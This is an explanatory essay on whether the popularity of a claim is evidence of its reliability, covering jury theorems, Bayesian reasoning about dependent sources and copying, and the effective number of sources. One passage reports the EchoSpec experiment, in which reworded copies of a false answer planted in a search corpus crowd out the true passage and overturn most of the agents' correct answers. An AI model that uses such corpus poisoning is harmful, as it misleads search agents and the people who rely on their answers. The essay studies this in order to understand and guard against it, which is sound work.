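# Popularity as evidence of reliability when much of the web is machine-written

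## The argument from popularity to reliability

Many people treat the popularity of a claim as evidence that it is true. A reader who finds the same date on several websites stops checking. Search engines rank a page higher when other sites link to it, and AI systems that answer from web pages tend to repeat what most of those pages say. The inference is often sound, but its strength depends on how the reports came to agree. Language models have changed how that happens, because they can reword one text into any number of others at almost no cost.

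Suppose someone asks an AI agent for the length of a bridge. The agent searches the web, finds 412 metres on thirty pages and 421 metres on two, and answers 412. If thirty people had measured the bridge separately, that would be the right choice. But one travel site may have swapped two digits and the other twenty-nine pages may have copied its figure, while the two pages that say 421 go back to two different surveys. The agent can't tell which happened from the number of pages that give each figure.

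A few terms help distinguish the two situations. A *report* is one published statement of a claim, such as a web page, an article, a post or a paper. Its *origin* is the observation, document or person it ultimately comes from. A *copy* is a report that repeats an earlier one, word for word or reworded, without separate evidence. *Popularity* is the number of reports, citations, links or endorsements that a claim or a source has, and *reliability* is the probability that what a source asserts is true. In the unlucky version of the bridge case, thirty reports share one origin and the other two each have their own. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses the same idea, which it calls an "evidence root", to grade search agents. A repost and the original article count as one root, while separate interviews, measurements or datasets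 count as several. An agent passes only if the sources it cites for its main claim go back to at least two roots.

Popularity is also evidence of things other than truth, and often better evidence of them. If millions of people play a song, then millions want to hear it, and a recipe site with many regular visitors is probably convenient to use. In matters of taste, the number of people who choose something is close to being the fact in question. But a bridge's length doesn't depend on how many people believe a given figure, so the figure's popularity is evidence of the length only if there is some connection between the bridge and the people who wrote about it.

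### Four premises

Written out, the step from "most reports give 412" to "the bridge is probably 412 metres long" rests on four premises:

1. Each source is more likely to assert the truth than any particular falsehood.
2. The sources are independent: once the truth of the matter is fixed, what one asserts tells you nothing more about what another will assert.
3. The visible count measures separate judgements.
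4. Those who repeat a claim filter out errors.

The argument does not always need all four. If every report is a separate judgement, nobody has repeated anybody, so there is nothing to filter. If most reports are copies, the count can still carry some information, provided the copiers were selective.

A source can satisfy the premise about truth and falsehood while being wrong most of the time. In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) showed this for voting by extending Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about choices between two options. Under the original theorem, if each voter decides independently and is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. List and Goodin extended this to any number of options, where the option with the most votes wins. Each voter then only needs to be more likely to pick the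 correct option than any single wrong one. Suppose there are three options, and each voter picks the correct one 40% of the time and the others 35% and 25% of the time. The correct option gets more votes than either of the others with probability 0.41 among 11 voters, 0.83 among 301 and 0.97 among 1,001. This probability rises slowly when the advantage is tiny. At 34% against 33% and 33%, it is only 0.49 even with 1,001 voters.

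The philosopher C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 why agreement among unreliable witnesses can be strong evidence, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes. False witnesses can choose from a very large number of stories, so two who invent theirs separately will rarely choose the same one. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing marbles from a huge lot and getting the single white one each time. Invented bridge lengths would vary in the same way. Slips of the pen vary less, since 412 is an easy mistake for 421, and people who share a popular misconception give the same wrong answer. On a question where one wrong answer is more tempting than the truth, this premise is false, and adding sources makes the most popular answer more likely to be wrong. List and Goodin note that the standard two-option theorem works just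 as dramatically in reverse when voters are more likely to be wrong than right.

In the limiting case, no single witness has any credibility. Laurence BonJour held in 1985 that agreement among independent witnesses could establish a story even then. Michael Huemer in 1997, and Erik Olsson more generally in 2002, proved that it cannot, given the usual probabilistic definition of independence. If neither report alone changes the probability of the claim, neither do the two together. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, replies that this result depends on the probabilistic framework. In a rival model, which accepts whichever set of hypotheses best fits a network of explanations and conflicts, one witness alone supports neither honesty nor deception, but two who agree support honesty. That may well describe how people reason about testimony.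 Huemer's theorem still holds for anyone who wants a probability, so a thousand websites that would each print 412 whatever the length of the bridge provide no more evidence of its length than one does, which is none.

Independence is harder to see from outside. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) imagines three analysts who predict that a firm will default. One has examined the audited accounts, another has payment data from the firm's banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different, detailed arguments that all rely on one credit-rating report. Each group casts three votes, and a reader who sees only the votes cannot tell the groups apart. Independence can also fail without copying. Two surveyors who work separately and never meet will share an error if their tapes come from the same faulty batch.

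The premise about the count concerns whether the number on the screen is a number of judgements. In news it often is not. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, drew 200,000 English articles from a 2017–2019 news archive and found that 18.9% of them had a near-copy at another outlet. This is a lower bound, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and many copies' partners lay outside it. Most groups of matching articles were small, but 165 spanned 11 to 50 outlets. Of the 150 matched pairs that the researchers classified, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 were articles shared between titles with the same owner, 22 were other licensed content, and 27 were false alarms, such as matching login pages. All of this predates the mass use of language models, and none of it involves deception. Newspapers, for example, pay agencies for the right to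 print their stories.

Whether such repetition filters out errors depends on whether editors check stories and drop the doubtful ones before printing. If they do, the surviving copies are better evidence than the original alone. Metales and colleagues cite work by Justin Lewis and colleagues (2008) on British national newspapers, which found that most press articles relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material. Heavy reliance does not prove that nobody checked, but it makes it hard to assume that every paper did. The premise that repetition filters out errors is false if people pass on whatever they receive. Wide repetition even counts against a claim if people prefer a startling error to a dull truth.

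### What a report is worth

Bayes' rule puts numbers on all this. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out, the odds after seeing a piece of evidence are the odds before it times a single factor:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the bridge must be either 412 or 421 metres long and both figures are equally likely beforehand, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A source with reliability 0.7 gives the right figure with probability 0.7 and the wrong one with probability 0.3. One report of 412 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The odds that the bridge is 412 metres long become 7 to 3, which is a probability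 of 0.7, the same as the source's reliability.

A second, independent report multiplies the odds by 7/3 again. They are now 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.845. A third brings them to 343 to 27, a probability of about 0.93.

Suppose instead that the second and third reports are copies of the first, made by people who would have reprinted whatever figure they found. Given the first report, the copies were certain to give 412 whether or not 412 was right. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 0.70 however many copies there are. The ratio rises above 1 only if the copiers would have rejected a false figure more often than a true one, as the filtering premise assumes.

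Lewis's point about scattered errors follows from the same rule. Suppose the bridge could have any of eleven lengths, all equally likely beforehand, and each source gives the true one 20% of the time and each of the ten wrong ones 8% of the time. The probability that a single report is correct is 0.20. If three independent reports agree, the probability that their shared answer is correct is 0.61, and if five agree, it is 0.91.

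Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, as Arbital also explains, so each report adds a fixed amount to the total. Counting reports therefore gives the correct answer when they are independent and equally reliable, and otherwise only by luck. With thirty pages for 412 and two for 421, counting leaves a surplus of 28 reports for 412. At reliability 0.7, that means odds of about twenty billion to one, and even at 0.55, hardly better than a coin toss, the odds are about 275 to 1. Nobody should be so sure of a figure from travel sites. This confidence comes mostly from assuming that the reports are independent. If the thirty pages are copies of one report and the two others are independent, all at reliability 0.7, the odds for 412 are 7/3 × 3/7 × 3/7, or 3 to 7. The probability of 412 is then 0.30, and the agent should have answered 421.

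### Where a language model meets popularity

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and at each step they adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual continuation a little more probable. Popularity first matters here, because a sentence that appears on a thousand pages can cause about a thousand such adjustments unless the developers remove the duplicates beforehand. Metales and colleagues describe an experiment by Churina and colleagues (2025), who continued training the Qwen 2.5 models on texts with a growing share of false claims and found that the models' answers flipped much more often as that share rose. What a model learns this way comes without a list of sources. Bara points out that a model asked only to paraphrase a report may also correct it or add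 to it from what it learned in training, so the paraphrase can draw on a source that nobody has named.

Retrieval is the step in which a system fetches documents for a language model to answer from, so that the model doesn't rely on its training alone. Google says its AI features use its core search ranking to find the pages that the model then reads. These features can send several related queries at once for one question, but the same ranking serves them all. The ranking uses popularity because, according to Google, its systems often cannot determine from words or images alone whether something is incorrect. They instead use outward signals, including the number of good-quality pages that link to a page. Google says links from prominent websites are "generally a good sign that the information is trustworthy".

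Ranking pages by their links applies the argument from popularity on a large scale, and it has a formal defence. *Linking as voting* (Masterton, Olsson and Angere, 2016) treats each link as a vote and proves theorems like Condorcet's, assuming that people link independently and with minimal competence. But in those theorems, link ranking tracks a page's importance. People link to a page because it is useful, funny or notorious, and a ranking that captures all of this correctly may still put a page with a wrong figure at the top.

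An agent is a language model that can act in several steps. It decides whether to search, writes a query, reads the results, and then searches again or answers. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied this process in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The agents saw a small set of pages. One query returned about 14 results on ChatGPT, 9 on Claude and Grok, and 5 on DeepSeek, and ten web domains supplied 21% of all results on ChatGPT and 32% on Grok. The pages that agents cited came from more popular domains than the results as a whole, as measured by a ranking of sites by popularity. Amani and colleagues call the higher-ranked domains "more popular" in some places and "more authoritative" in others, which treats popularity as evidence of reliability.

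Because search results have so few places, thirty pages can crowd out two before the agent has compared anything. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) recreated this situation in *EchoSpec*. They took questions that required an agent to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and planted up to eight reworded copies of a false answer in a collection of 21 million passages, leaving the passage with the true answer in place. The agents could search up to four times and saw three passages per query. Eight copies overturned 58–73% of the answers that the same agents had got right on the clean collection. These were open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, well short of the leading commercial systems, but within that range size did not protect them. The 32-billion model lost 63% of its correct answers and the 7-billion model lost 61%.

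The planted copies did most of their damage by keeping agents from finding the true passage. In the three agents that Yang and colleagues examined more closely, searches reached the true passage 53–72% of the time with one planted copy and 20–31% with eight. The copies took the top places in the results, and the agents stopped searching once a passage gave them an answer. When an agent did retrieve the true passage, eight copies misled it no more often than one did (25–34% of the time against 27–39%). This comparison is imperfect because the questions on which an agent still found the passage among eight copies may have been easier. Earlier work found that number also matters among the texts a model does read. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) reported that language models choose the side with more evidence, and *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) reported that models with retrieval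 follow a majority rule.

Yang and colleagues also planted copies of the true answer, worded the same as the false copies except for the answer itself. Eight copies of the true answer raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, and eight copies of the false answer lowered it to 5–9%. The agents cut their searches short by about the same amount in both cases.

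## What makes sources independent, and what dependence costs

The argument from popularity assumes that sources are independent given the truth. Suppose the bridge is 412 metres long and each of two pages gives the right figure with probability 0.7. If the pages are independent, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.09. If the second page copies the first, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3.

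Independence has to be defined "given the truth", because otherwise good sources would rarely count as independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain this with two competent jurors in *Independent Opinions?* (2013). If one juror thinks the defendant is guilty, the defendant probably is guilty, so the other juror probably thinks so too. Their opinions are connected because both jurors respond to the facts of the case, which is the reason to consult jurors at all. The test for independence is to assume that the defendant is guilty (or innocent) and ask whether anything else still connects the two opinions.

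Sources often share influences other than the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that sunny weather makes jurors see the good in people. Even given that the defendant is innocent, one vote of "innocent" is then evidence of sunshine, which makes a second such vote more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann rely on a principle that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach published in 1956. Events that do not affect each other become independent once we hold fixed everything that influences more than one of them. It follows that sources are independent given the truth if none of them influences another and the truth is their only common influence. Dietrich and Spiekermann think that this rarely happens in practice.

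### Signs of independence that mislead

Sources can be dependent even if they never communicate. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating with each other. The advisers may still all be wrong because they have read the same overly favorable bank balance sheets or share a theory about how the prices of credit derivatives move.

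Separation can fail, leaving sources dependent given the truth, even when they have no influence in common. In an example from *Independent Opinions?*, an intelligence agency knows that two suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. One agent watches each house, and the agents cannot talk to each other. Suppose that each suspect goes out with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and that each agent predicts a meeting exactly when their suspect leaves. Before anyone knows whether the suspects met, one agent's prediction is no guide to the other's. If there was no meeting, the probability that the second agent predicted one is 1/3. But if the first agent predicted a meeting, that probability falls to 0, because the first suspect went out and so the second must have stayed in.

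Wording is a poor guide to whether sources are independent. The credit analysts in Bara's example wrote three different arguments from one report. Two surveyors who measure the bridge separately but fill in the same official form may produce identical sentences, and a program that deletes duplicates would then discard a real measurement.

Ownership is also a poor guide to whether sources are independent. Two rival property firms may publish estimates of a city's population that both come from the same census file, so they share any errors in it. The city's own statistics office may publish one estimate from a census and another from the number of water connections, and the errors in those two are mostly separate.

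Disagreement between sources rules out exact copying, but it doesn't show that they are independent. Jurors who split seven to five have all seen the same exhibits, and the split shows only that they interpreted them differently. A newspaper that always printed the opposite of its rival would depend on it completely, and anyone who had read the rival would learn nothing from the second paper because they could already predict what it said.

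Section 265 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* illustrates worthless confirmation with someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that the passage concerns memory. A person invents a sign for a private sensation and later tries to recover its meaning by remembering how the sign was first used. Nothing apart from the memory fixes what that first use was, so the memory would have to confirm itself. The newspaper buyer is slightly better off, because a second copy can show that a strange digit in the first was a printing error, though it cannot show that the reporter had the figure right.

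### The jury theorem and its ceiling

Condorcet's jury theorem illustrates how much independence matters. If 11 people choose between two options and each is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such people, it is right about 98% of the time. For 100,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time, Dietrich and Spiekermann put the probability of a correct majority at about 0.99999999987, or about one error in eight billion questions. Since no real electorate comes close to that accuracy, they conclude that the independence premise must be false.

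Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, identify one way in which independence fails. Jurors observe a body of evidence, such as testimony and exhibits, rather than the crime itself, and that evidence can mislead. For example, the wind might carry an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty" will suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to be wrong as well. The votes are therefore dependent given the truth, although they can still be independent given the evidence.

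The model separates two probabilities. One, *e*, is the probability that the evidence points to the truth, in the sense that an ideal observer would draw the right conclusion from it. The other, *q*, is the probability that a majority of the jury draws the same conclusion as the ideal observer. The majority is right if it reads good evidence well or misleading evidence badly:

probability of a correct majority = *e* × *q* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *q*)

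Suppose that the evidence points to the truth 90% of the time and that each juror reads it correctly 60% of the time. One juror is then right 58% of the time. With 101 jurors, the probability *q* that the majority reads the evidence correctly is about 0.98, and the majority is right about 88% of the time. Adding more jurors pushes *q* towards 1, but the jury's reliability can't rise above 90% because all the jurors rely on the same evidence.

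The ceiling also limits how strongly a verdict can support guilt. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, even a unanimous "guilty" vote from an enormous jury raises the probability of guilt only to 90%. A court that convicts only above 95% could never convict on such evidence, even with a jury of ten million, as Dietrich and List put it. In a jury that large, the size of the majority makes no difference. If the evidence points to guilt and each juror reads it correctly 60% of the time, about 60% will vote "guilty", so a 60% vote supports the verdict as strongly as a unanimous one.

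Large groups can even do worse than their individual members. Dietrich and Spiekermann divide questions into easy ones, on which each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and hard ones, on which the evidence or circumstances make each person more likely to be wrong. As a group grows, its majority becomes right on nearly all the easy questions and wrong on nearly all the hard ones. Suppose 60% of questions are easy, with each person right 95% of the time, and each person is right 45% of the time on the other 40%. One person picked at random is then right on 75% of all questions, while the majority of a huge crowd is right on 60%.

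Redefining independence to rescue the jury theorem creates a problem. People's judgments become independent once we hold fixed the evidence and everything else they share. But if the shared evidence is misleading, each person is more likely to be wrong than right, so the theorem's premise that each person is competent fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, call this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

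Dependence is less damaging when newcomers bring evidence of their own. In papers from 1992 to 1995, Krishna Ladha showed that shared information correlates people's votes even if they never influence one another, and proved jury theorems that need much less independence than Condorcet's. In Ladha's 1992 model, voters may belong to a common school of thought, but according to Dietrich and List each vote also depends directly on the truth. If the correlation is not too high, the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, only more slowly. A thousand more visitors to the bridge with tape measures would help even if they had all taken the same surveying course, whereas a thousand more readers of one survey would soon find nothing new in it.

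### The effective number of sources

The information lost to dependence can be measured more exactly when sources give numerical estimates. The effective number of sources is the number of independent sources that would carry as much information as a given set of dependent ones. Under simple assumptions, it has a short formula.

Suppose *m* reports each estimate the length of the bridge. Each report's error is its estimate minus the true length, and errors in either direction are equally likely. Let *v* be the variance of each error, which is the average of its square, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two reports. If *r* is 0, one report's error doesn't help predict another's, and if *r* is 1, all the reports make the same error.

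A reader who averages the reports makes an error equal to the sum of the *m* errors divided by *m*. Squaring that sum produces *m* squared errors, which average *v*, and *m*(*m* − 1) products of two different errors, which average *rv*. Therefore:

variance of the average = [*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv*] / *m*² = *v*[1 + *r*(*m* − 1)] / *m*

For *n* independent reports, *r* is 0 and the variance of the average is simply *v*/*n*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number:

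*n* = *m* / [1 + *r*(*m* − 1)]

With 100 reports and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 30.7, so the reports are worth about 3.3 independent ones. As *m* grows, *n* approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it. At this correlation, the first ten reports are worth 2.7 independent sources, the next ninety add about half a source, and any number of further reports would add less than a tenth of one.

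| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 reports | Worth of 100 reports | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A correlation of 0.01 is so small that few people would ever notice it, yet it halves the worth of 100 reports.

Survey statisticians use this formula to correct for the similarity of people who live near each other, a use Bara traces to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) credit its use for dependent sources to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Clemen and Winkler considered decision-makers who gather information from several sources, and found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

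The formula assumes that all the reports have the same variance and that every pair has the same correlation. The bridge pages badly violate the second assumption, because thirty of them share one error and the other two each have their own. Putting the average correlation of all the pairs, about 0.88, into the formula gives 1.1 independent sources for the 32 pages. That number is accurate for a reader who averages all 32 pages and so counts the travel site's figure thirty times. A reader who knew which pages were copies would average the three distinct figures and have three sources. The average correlation therefore understates the information in the pages, because it leaves out who copied whom.

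The third assumption is that errors are normal, meaning that they follow a bell curve. The variance of an average doesn't depend on it, but the stronger claim that *m* dependent reports contain exactly as much information as *n* independent ones does depend on it. Swapped digits don't follow a bell curve, and neither do answers to yes-or-no questions. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, showed that a panel of dependent experts is always worth some equal or smaller number of independent ones, but that in some cases one can only find upper and lower bounds for that number.

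Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for yes-or-no reports. In their model, a source is right or wrong about a question, and each of three reports passes on the source's answer with some chance of reversing it. Each report is right 65% of the time overall. If the correlation between two reports' being correct is 0.3, three reports that agree provide as much evidence as 1.70 independent ones. If it is 0.6, they provide as much as 1.27. The formula for normal errors gives 1.88 and 1.36, which are slightly too high for this case.

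### Several reports from one origin

The correlation *r* has so far been a number taken from nowhere. Bara derives it from a model of how reports come about. An origin, such as a survey of the bridge, measures the truth with some error. Each report then reads the origin and adds an error of its own, like the misprint in the newspaper. If the origin's error has variance *s* and each reading error has variance *t*, and all these errors are independent, the average of *m* reports from one origin has this variance:

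variance of the average = *s* + *t*/*m*

More readings shrink the second term but do not change the first. The correlation between two reports is *s*/(*s* + *t*), the share of a report's error variance that comes from the origin. Substituting this correlation into the earlier formula gives the same answer.

Suppose a survey of the bridge is typically off by 3 metres, and people who read the length from its faded chart are typically off by another 4. (These are standard deviations, the square roots of the variances, so *s* is 9 and *t* is 16.) A single report is then typically off by 5 metres. The average of 16 people's readings of the chart is off by about 3.2 metres, and adding more readers can't bring it below 3. If the survey's result is clearly printed and everyone copies it exactly, *t* is 0, and the average of a thousand copies is off by 3 metres, the same as a single copy. But if 16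 people each read a different survey, and the surveys' errors are independent, their average is off by only 1.25 metres, and adding more such surveys would bring the error ever closer to zero.

So several reports from one origin can be worth more than a single report. A second person reading the chart reduces the typical error from 5 metres to 4.1. But the readers cannot learn more about the bridge than the survey contains. Bara proves this limit for any kind of processing, including summaries, translations and critiques, as long as the reports draw on nothing else.

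Readers may also misread in the same way. If the chart's 1 looks like a 7, many people will make the same mistake, and averaging will not remove it. Bara expects AI agents that run on the same underlying model to share errors like this. If reading errors have a correlation of 0.5 in the example, the limit rises from 3 metres to 4.1, and an unlimited number of such readers would do no better than two people who misread independently. Separate origins can also share errors, for instance when the same interference affects two sensors. A complete record of who read what would not reveal errors shared between origins. Bara also proves that the texts of the reports alone cannot, in general, even reveal who read what.

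Bara tested the model on a language model of the Haiku class, Anthropic's line of small models. The language model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies, so it could not have learned the revenues in training. Each memo gave one part of the revenue directly, another as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter, and the language model had to work out the total. True revenues averaged 500 with a standard deviation of 100. The total implied by each memo was typically off by 50, and the language model's arithmetic added further errors.

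A program then combined the model's answers into an estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The interval's coverage is the share of cases in which it does. One version of the program treated all the answers as independent. Its coverage over 300 companies was 0.940 with one answer per company, but fell to 0.263 with 32 answers, all from readings of the same memo. By Bara's figures, averaging 32 readings reduced the typical error only from about 96 to 87, whereas the assumption of independence implied an error of about 16.

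A second version of the program knew which answers came from the same memo and applied the shared-origin formula. Its coverage stayed between 0.850 and 0.940. To check that shared origins, not the number of answers, caused the trouble, Bara used 16 answers each time and varied how many memos they came from. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 for the version that assumed independence and 0.860 for the other. With 16 memos, one for each answer, both versions reached 0.927.

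The second version still fell short of 95% coverage because the model tended to repeat its own mistakes. Using 100 other companies, Bara estimated that the model's reading errors on the same memo had a correlation of 0.719. Including this correlation raised coverage to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara added the correction after seeing the simpler formula fail, so the result is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance, though none of the correction's parameters came from the companies used for the test. With the measured correlation, 32 answers were worth about 1.2 independent ones, compared with about 2.8 if the model's reading errors had been independent. Using different models would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

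These results come from one small model and one kind of artificial memo. A stronger model would make fewer arithmetic errors, which would improve each answer but would not make it any safer to count the answers as independent reports. If a model read every memo perfectly, its 32 answers would all repeat the memo's total. They would still be off by 50, and a program that treated them as independent would still produce 95% intervals that contained the truth only about 27% of the time.

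## Whether someone who repeats a claim adds evidence

Many reports fall between a fresh measurement and a blind copy. An editor who finds the length of the bridge on another site may leave the figure out because it doesn't fit their memory of walking across the bridge, or because they know the site is careless. If editors do this often enough, the figures they print deserve more trust than the figures they read, even though none of the editors has measured anything. Philosophers who study testimony disagree about when repetition adds support, and about what a reader should assume when nobody knows how the repeaters behave.

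### The guru's followers

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard argument against counting repeaters in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and considers whether the novice should count the other experts on each side. But one side may consist of a guru and followers who believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are right and wrong about the same things as the guru, so they are exactly as reliable. A rule that gives some weight to everyone who does better than chance would therefore count each of them, even though a novice who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs.

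Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule. Call the guru A and a follower B, and suppose that both assert a claim. If the claim is true, the probability of this is the probability that A asserts it, times the probability that B repeats it once A has done so. The same holds if the claim is false. Dividing the product for a true claim by the product for a false one gives A's own likelihood ratio multiplied by a factor *w*, which is the weight of B's repetition:

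*w* = P(B repeats A's claim | the claim is true) / P(B repeats A's claim | the claim is false)

A slavish follower has a weight *w* of 1, as the copied bridge reports did. Someone who repeats 40% of A's true claims and 40% of A's false ones also has a weight of 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A discriminating repeater, who passes on true claims more often than false ones, has a weight above 1.

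Suppose the 412-metre figure has a probability of 0.70 after A's report, which is odds of 7 to 3. If B repeats 90% of A's true claims and 45% of the false ones, the ratio *w* is 2. When B repeats the figure, the odds double to 14 to 3, and the probability rises to about 0.82. Only the ratio matters, so an editor who repeats 2% of true claims and 1% of false ones adds just as much evidence.

| What B does | Repeats if true | Repeats if false | Weight | Probability after B's report |
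|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.70 |
| Copies 40% at random | 40% | 40% | 1 | 0.70 |
| Catches some errors | 90% | 45% | 2 | 0.82 |
| Prefers startling errors | 3% | 6% | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Measures independently, with reliability 0.7 | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 0.84 |

The editor who catches some errors is nearly as useful as a second surveyor, even though the editor publishes only figures that A has already published. B therefore doesn't have to be fully independent of A to add evidence. Goldman describes two ways B can have a weight above 1. B may reach the claim without relying on A, as a second eyewitness does. Or B may start from A's reasons, look for objections that A never considered, and accept the claim only after answering them.

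Readers rarely know whether someone who repeats a claim has checked it or just copied it. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may assume that experts' opinions are independent of one another. Goldman rejects this assumption because people who work in the same field often learn from the same third person. A reader who is unsure can average the rates. If B is equally likely to copy everything or to catch errors at the rates above, B repeats 95% of true claims and 72.5% of false ones. The weight is then 1.3, and the probability rises only to 0.75.

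When several people repeat a claim, the weight of each report depends on the reports before it. Three error-catching editors who check in unrelated ways multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2, which raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.95. If all three look the figure up in the same guidebook, and so always accept or reject it together, the first contributes a weight of 2 and the others add nothing. Bara calls a further report an "epistemic Sybil" if it carries no information about the truth beyond the reports already admitted. The name comes from attacks in which one participant creates many false identities. The definition doesn't mention shared origins, because two people who read the same evidence may each notice something the other missed.

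### Choosing whom to follow

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general. People who know little about a subject may still be good at telling who knows a lot about it, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise. In his example, reported by Alves and Posselt in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, sensible people who could not forecast the weather themselves may know a forecaster's record, so their trust in the forecast is a further reason to believe it.

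The weight formula can accommodate Coady's point if the reader is unsure how good A is. Suppose A is equally likely to be a careful source, right 90% of the time, or a careless one, right 50% of the time. A's report of 412 then has a 0.70 probability of being right. B knows nothing about bridges but can partly tell which sites are careful, and follows 80% of careful sources and 20% of careless ones. When B repeats A's figure, the probability that A is careful rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability that 412 is right rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.82. B's repetition supports the figure as much as the approval of the editor who caught half of A's errors, even though B never considered the figure itself.

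So Goldman's theorem still holds for followers with equal rates, but there are fewer of them than the guru example suggests. What B adds also depends on what the reader already knows. If the reader is already certain that A is careful, B's repeating the figure leaves the probability at 0.9. If B decided once to trust A and has reprinted A's figures ever since, a hundred reprinted figures reflect only one judgement about A.

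The dispute matters when a large majority relies on the work of a few. Goldman would not advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, assuming that creationists depend more heavily on their leaders. Andrew Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's book of that title, applies the idea of meta-expertise to climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their conclusions from a few colleagues, their agreement would still support those conclusions, because they are well placed to judge which colleagues to believe. Both verdicts can be right, since the size of a majority does not show how well its members choose whom to believe, and both verdicts depend on that.

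Jennifer Lackey (2013) more directly attacks the principle that an additional opinion should move someone only so far as it is independent of opinions already counted, which Adam Elga had called "completely uncontroversial". Lackey replies that people who depend on a source can still assess its reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare what they hear with what they already believe. Alves and Posselt illustrate this with a food analyst who did not test a pizza for gluten but accepts a trusted colleague's result. The analyst would have rejected the result if it had conflicted with what the analyst knows about food testing. On Lackey's view, the analyst's agreement adds support even though it rests entirely on the colleague's word.

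Lackey accepts that a mere parrot adds no evidence, but thinks this has little to do with dependence. She argues that someone who would accept anything is irrational, and so is not the equal of the person they parrot. Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), replies that this works only if "equals" means people who are equally likely to reason well. If it means people who are equally likely to be right, the parrot and the original are equals, because they always give the same answer. Only dependence can then explain why the parrot's opinion is worthless. The second definition suits the web better. A site that copies a good encyclopedia word for word will have an excellent record, but you can't tell from that record whether anyone at the site ever rejected an error.

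Barnett also gives an example in which nobody is irrational and nobody copies. Two rules of thumb for telling a chick's sex are each right 90% of the time. Dawn uses one and judges a chick to be female. Millions of other people use the other rule, which none of them can misapply, and judge the same chick to be male. The two verdicts deserve equal confidence. If Dawn had said nothing, the millions would justify a confidence of 0.9 that the chick is male, but so would any one of them, even if they had never met and each had discovered the rule alone.

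### Agreement that could have failed

According to Barnett, an outsider could have predicted the agreement in all these cases. B's opinion is completely dependent on A's if someone who knew A's opinion and how B operates could have been certain of B's opinion in advance.

Barnett tests the account on a logic exam. Beth gets five answers in six right, and Chad copies her answers. If Chad copies blindly, his agreement adds nothing. If he instead checks each answer, has a 50% chance of correcting a mistake, and never changes a correct answer, he agrees with Beth every time she is right and half the time she is wrong. His agreement then has a weight of 2 and raises the probability that the answer is right from 0.83 to 0.91. Agreement from an independent student as good as Beth would raise it to 0.96.

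Chad might instead copy Beth only after deciding that she is a reliable student. An onlooker can then learn of his decision from the copying, as in Coady's argument, but one who already knows that Chad trusts Beth gains no further evidence from it. Chad's good opinion of Beth would support her answer just as well if he were ill and missed the exam.

B's agreement can add no evidence even when it is uncertain whether B will agree. Barnett imagines that Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer unless it shows a six, and writes the opposite if it does. Nobody who knows Beth's answer can be sure of his, and he is right more often than not. But he agrees with her five times in six whether she is right or wrong, so his weight is 1. Similarly, the agreement of any language model that sometimes changes a figure at random while rewording a page would add no evidence for someone who had read the page.

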